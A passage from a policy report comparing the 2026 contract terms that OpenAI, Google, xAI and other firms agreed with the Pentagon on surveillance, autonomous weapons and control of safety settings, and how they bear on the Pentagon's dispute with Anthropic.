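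Google followed on April 27 with a contract allowing "any lawful government purpose." According to contract language quoted by The Next Web, Google's system isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either "without appropriate human oversight and control." In contracts, "should not" usually expresses a wish rather than the duty that "shall not" would create. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, in which case even mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough oversight.

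Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, then at DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage." Google said it remained committed to the "consensus" against using AI for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee about mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public, so unseen clauses might weaken the guarantee. Google still faced a milder backlash than OpenAI. The staff letter against the deal had about a thousand signatures by early May, but the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract because management had never clearly announced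 it.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its Secret and most highly classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The eight companies included Nvidia and the startup Reflection, which both work on open models that customers can run and modify without the supplier. Warren noted in July that Reflection had not yet released a model publicly.

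The table gives the known terms, with Anthropic's rejected ones for comparison.

| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (rejected) | Lawful uses outside its two limits | No mass surveillance | No lethal strikes without a human | Built into the model before delivery |
| xAI | All lawful use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
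| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | None that is deliberate, even with bought data | None where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not," without appropriate oversight | "Should not," without appropriate oversight | Google must adjust them on request |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

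*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) cites a person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. The person didn't name the company. It could be OpenAI or Google, so the unpublished contracts may contain no such language.

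### Whether OpenAI's deal undercut Anthropic

OpenAI says its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's." The comparison is with the contract Anthropic signed in 2025, which Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* distinguishes from the one Anthropic was negotiating when the talks collapsed. Mowshowitz also notes that the public knows few details of any of these contracts. On the evidence available, OpenAI kept better means of enforcement than Anthropic had in 2025 but accepted a much weaker rule on weapons. OpenAI's March rule on surveillance comes close to Anthropic's.

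OpenAI won something by negotiating. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. If the Pentagon had been willing to give Anthropic the March wording on purchased data, the two sides might have settled at least half of their dispute. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies terms that he withheld from Anthropic. A Pentagon official gave Axios a different explanation, saying that Anthropic's leaders "have their own personal vendettas."

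The opposing view is that Anthropic could hold out only while it was hard to replace. As its talks with Anthropic deteriorated, the Pentagon began working on an alternative with OpenAI, so Hegseth could carry out his threat knowing another leading lab was ready. A week before the deadline, it wasn't clear that he would have a replacement. A senior official was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use," but *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reported that people familiar with the talks said the matter was less settled.

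If OpenAI had refused to sign, dropping Claude would have been riskier and two leading labs would have been shown to insist on the same limits, although the Pentagon would still have had xAI, which had already signed. Altman had the most influence before he signed. As part of the deal, OpenAI asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic, but it hasn't said that this was a condition of signing. Hegseth signed the designation four days later. Pentagon officials later hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its limits, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

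OpenAI's safeguards may now be at risk too. Judge Henderson, dissenting from the September ruling against Anthropic, warned that any company that replaced it would risk the same designation if it resisted the secretary's demands. OpenAI says it can change its filters while the military is using its models. So if those filters block something the Pentagon wants to do, Hegseth or a successor could designate OpenAI as well.
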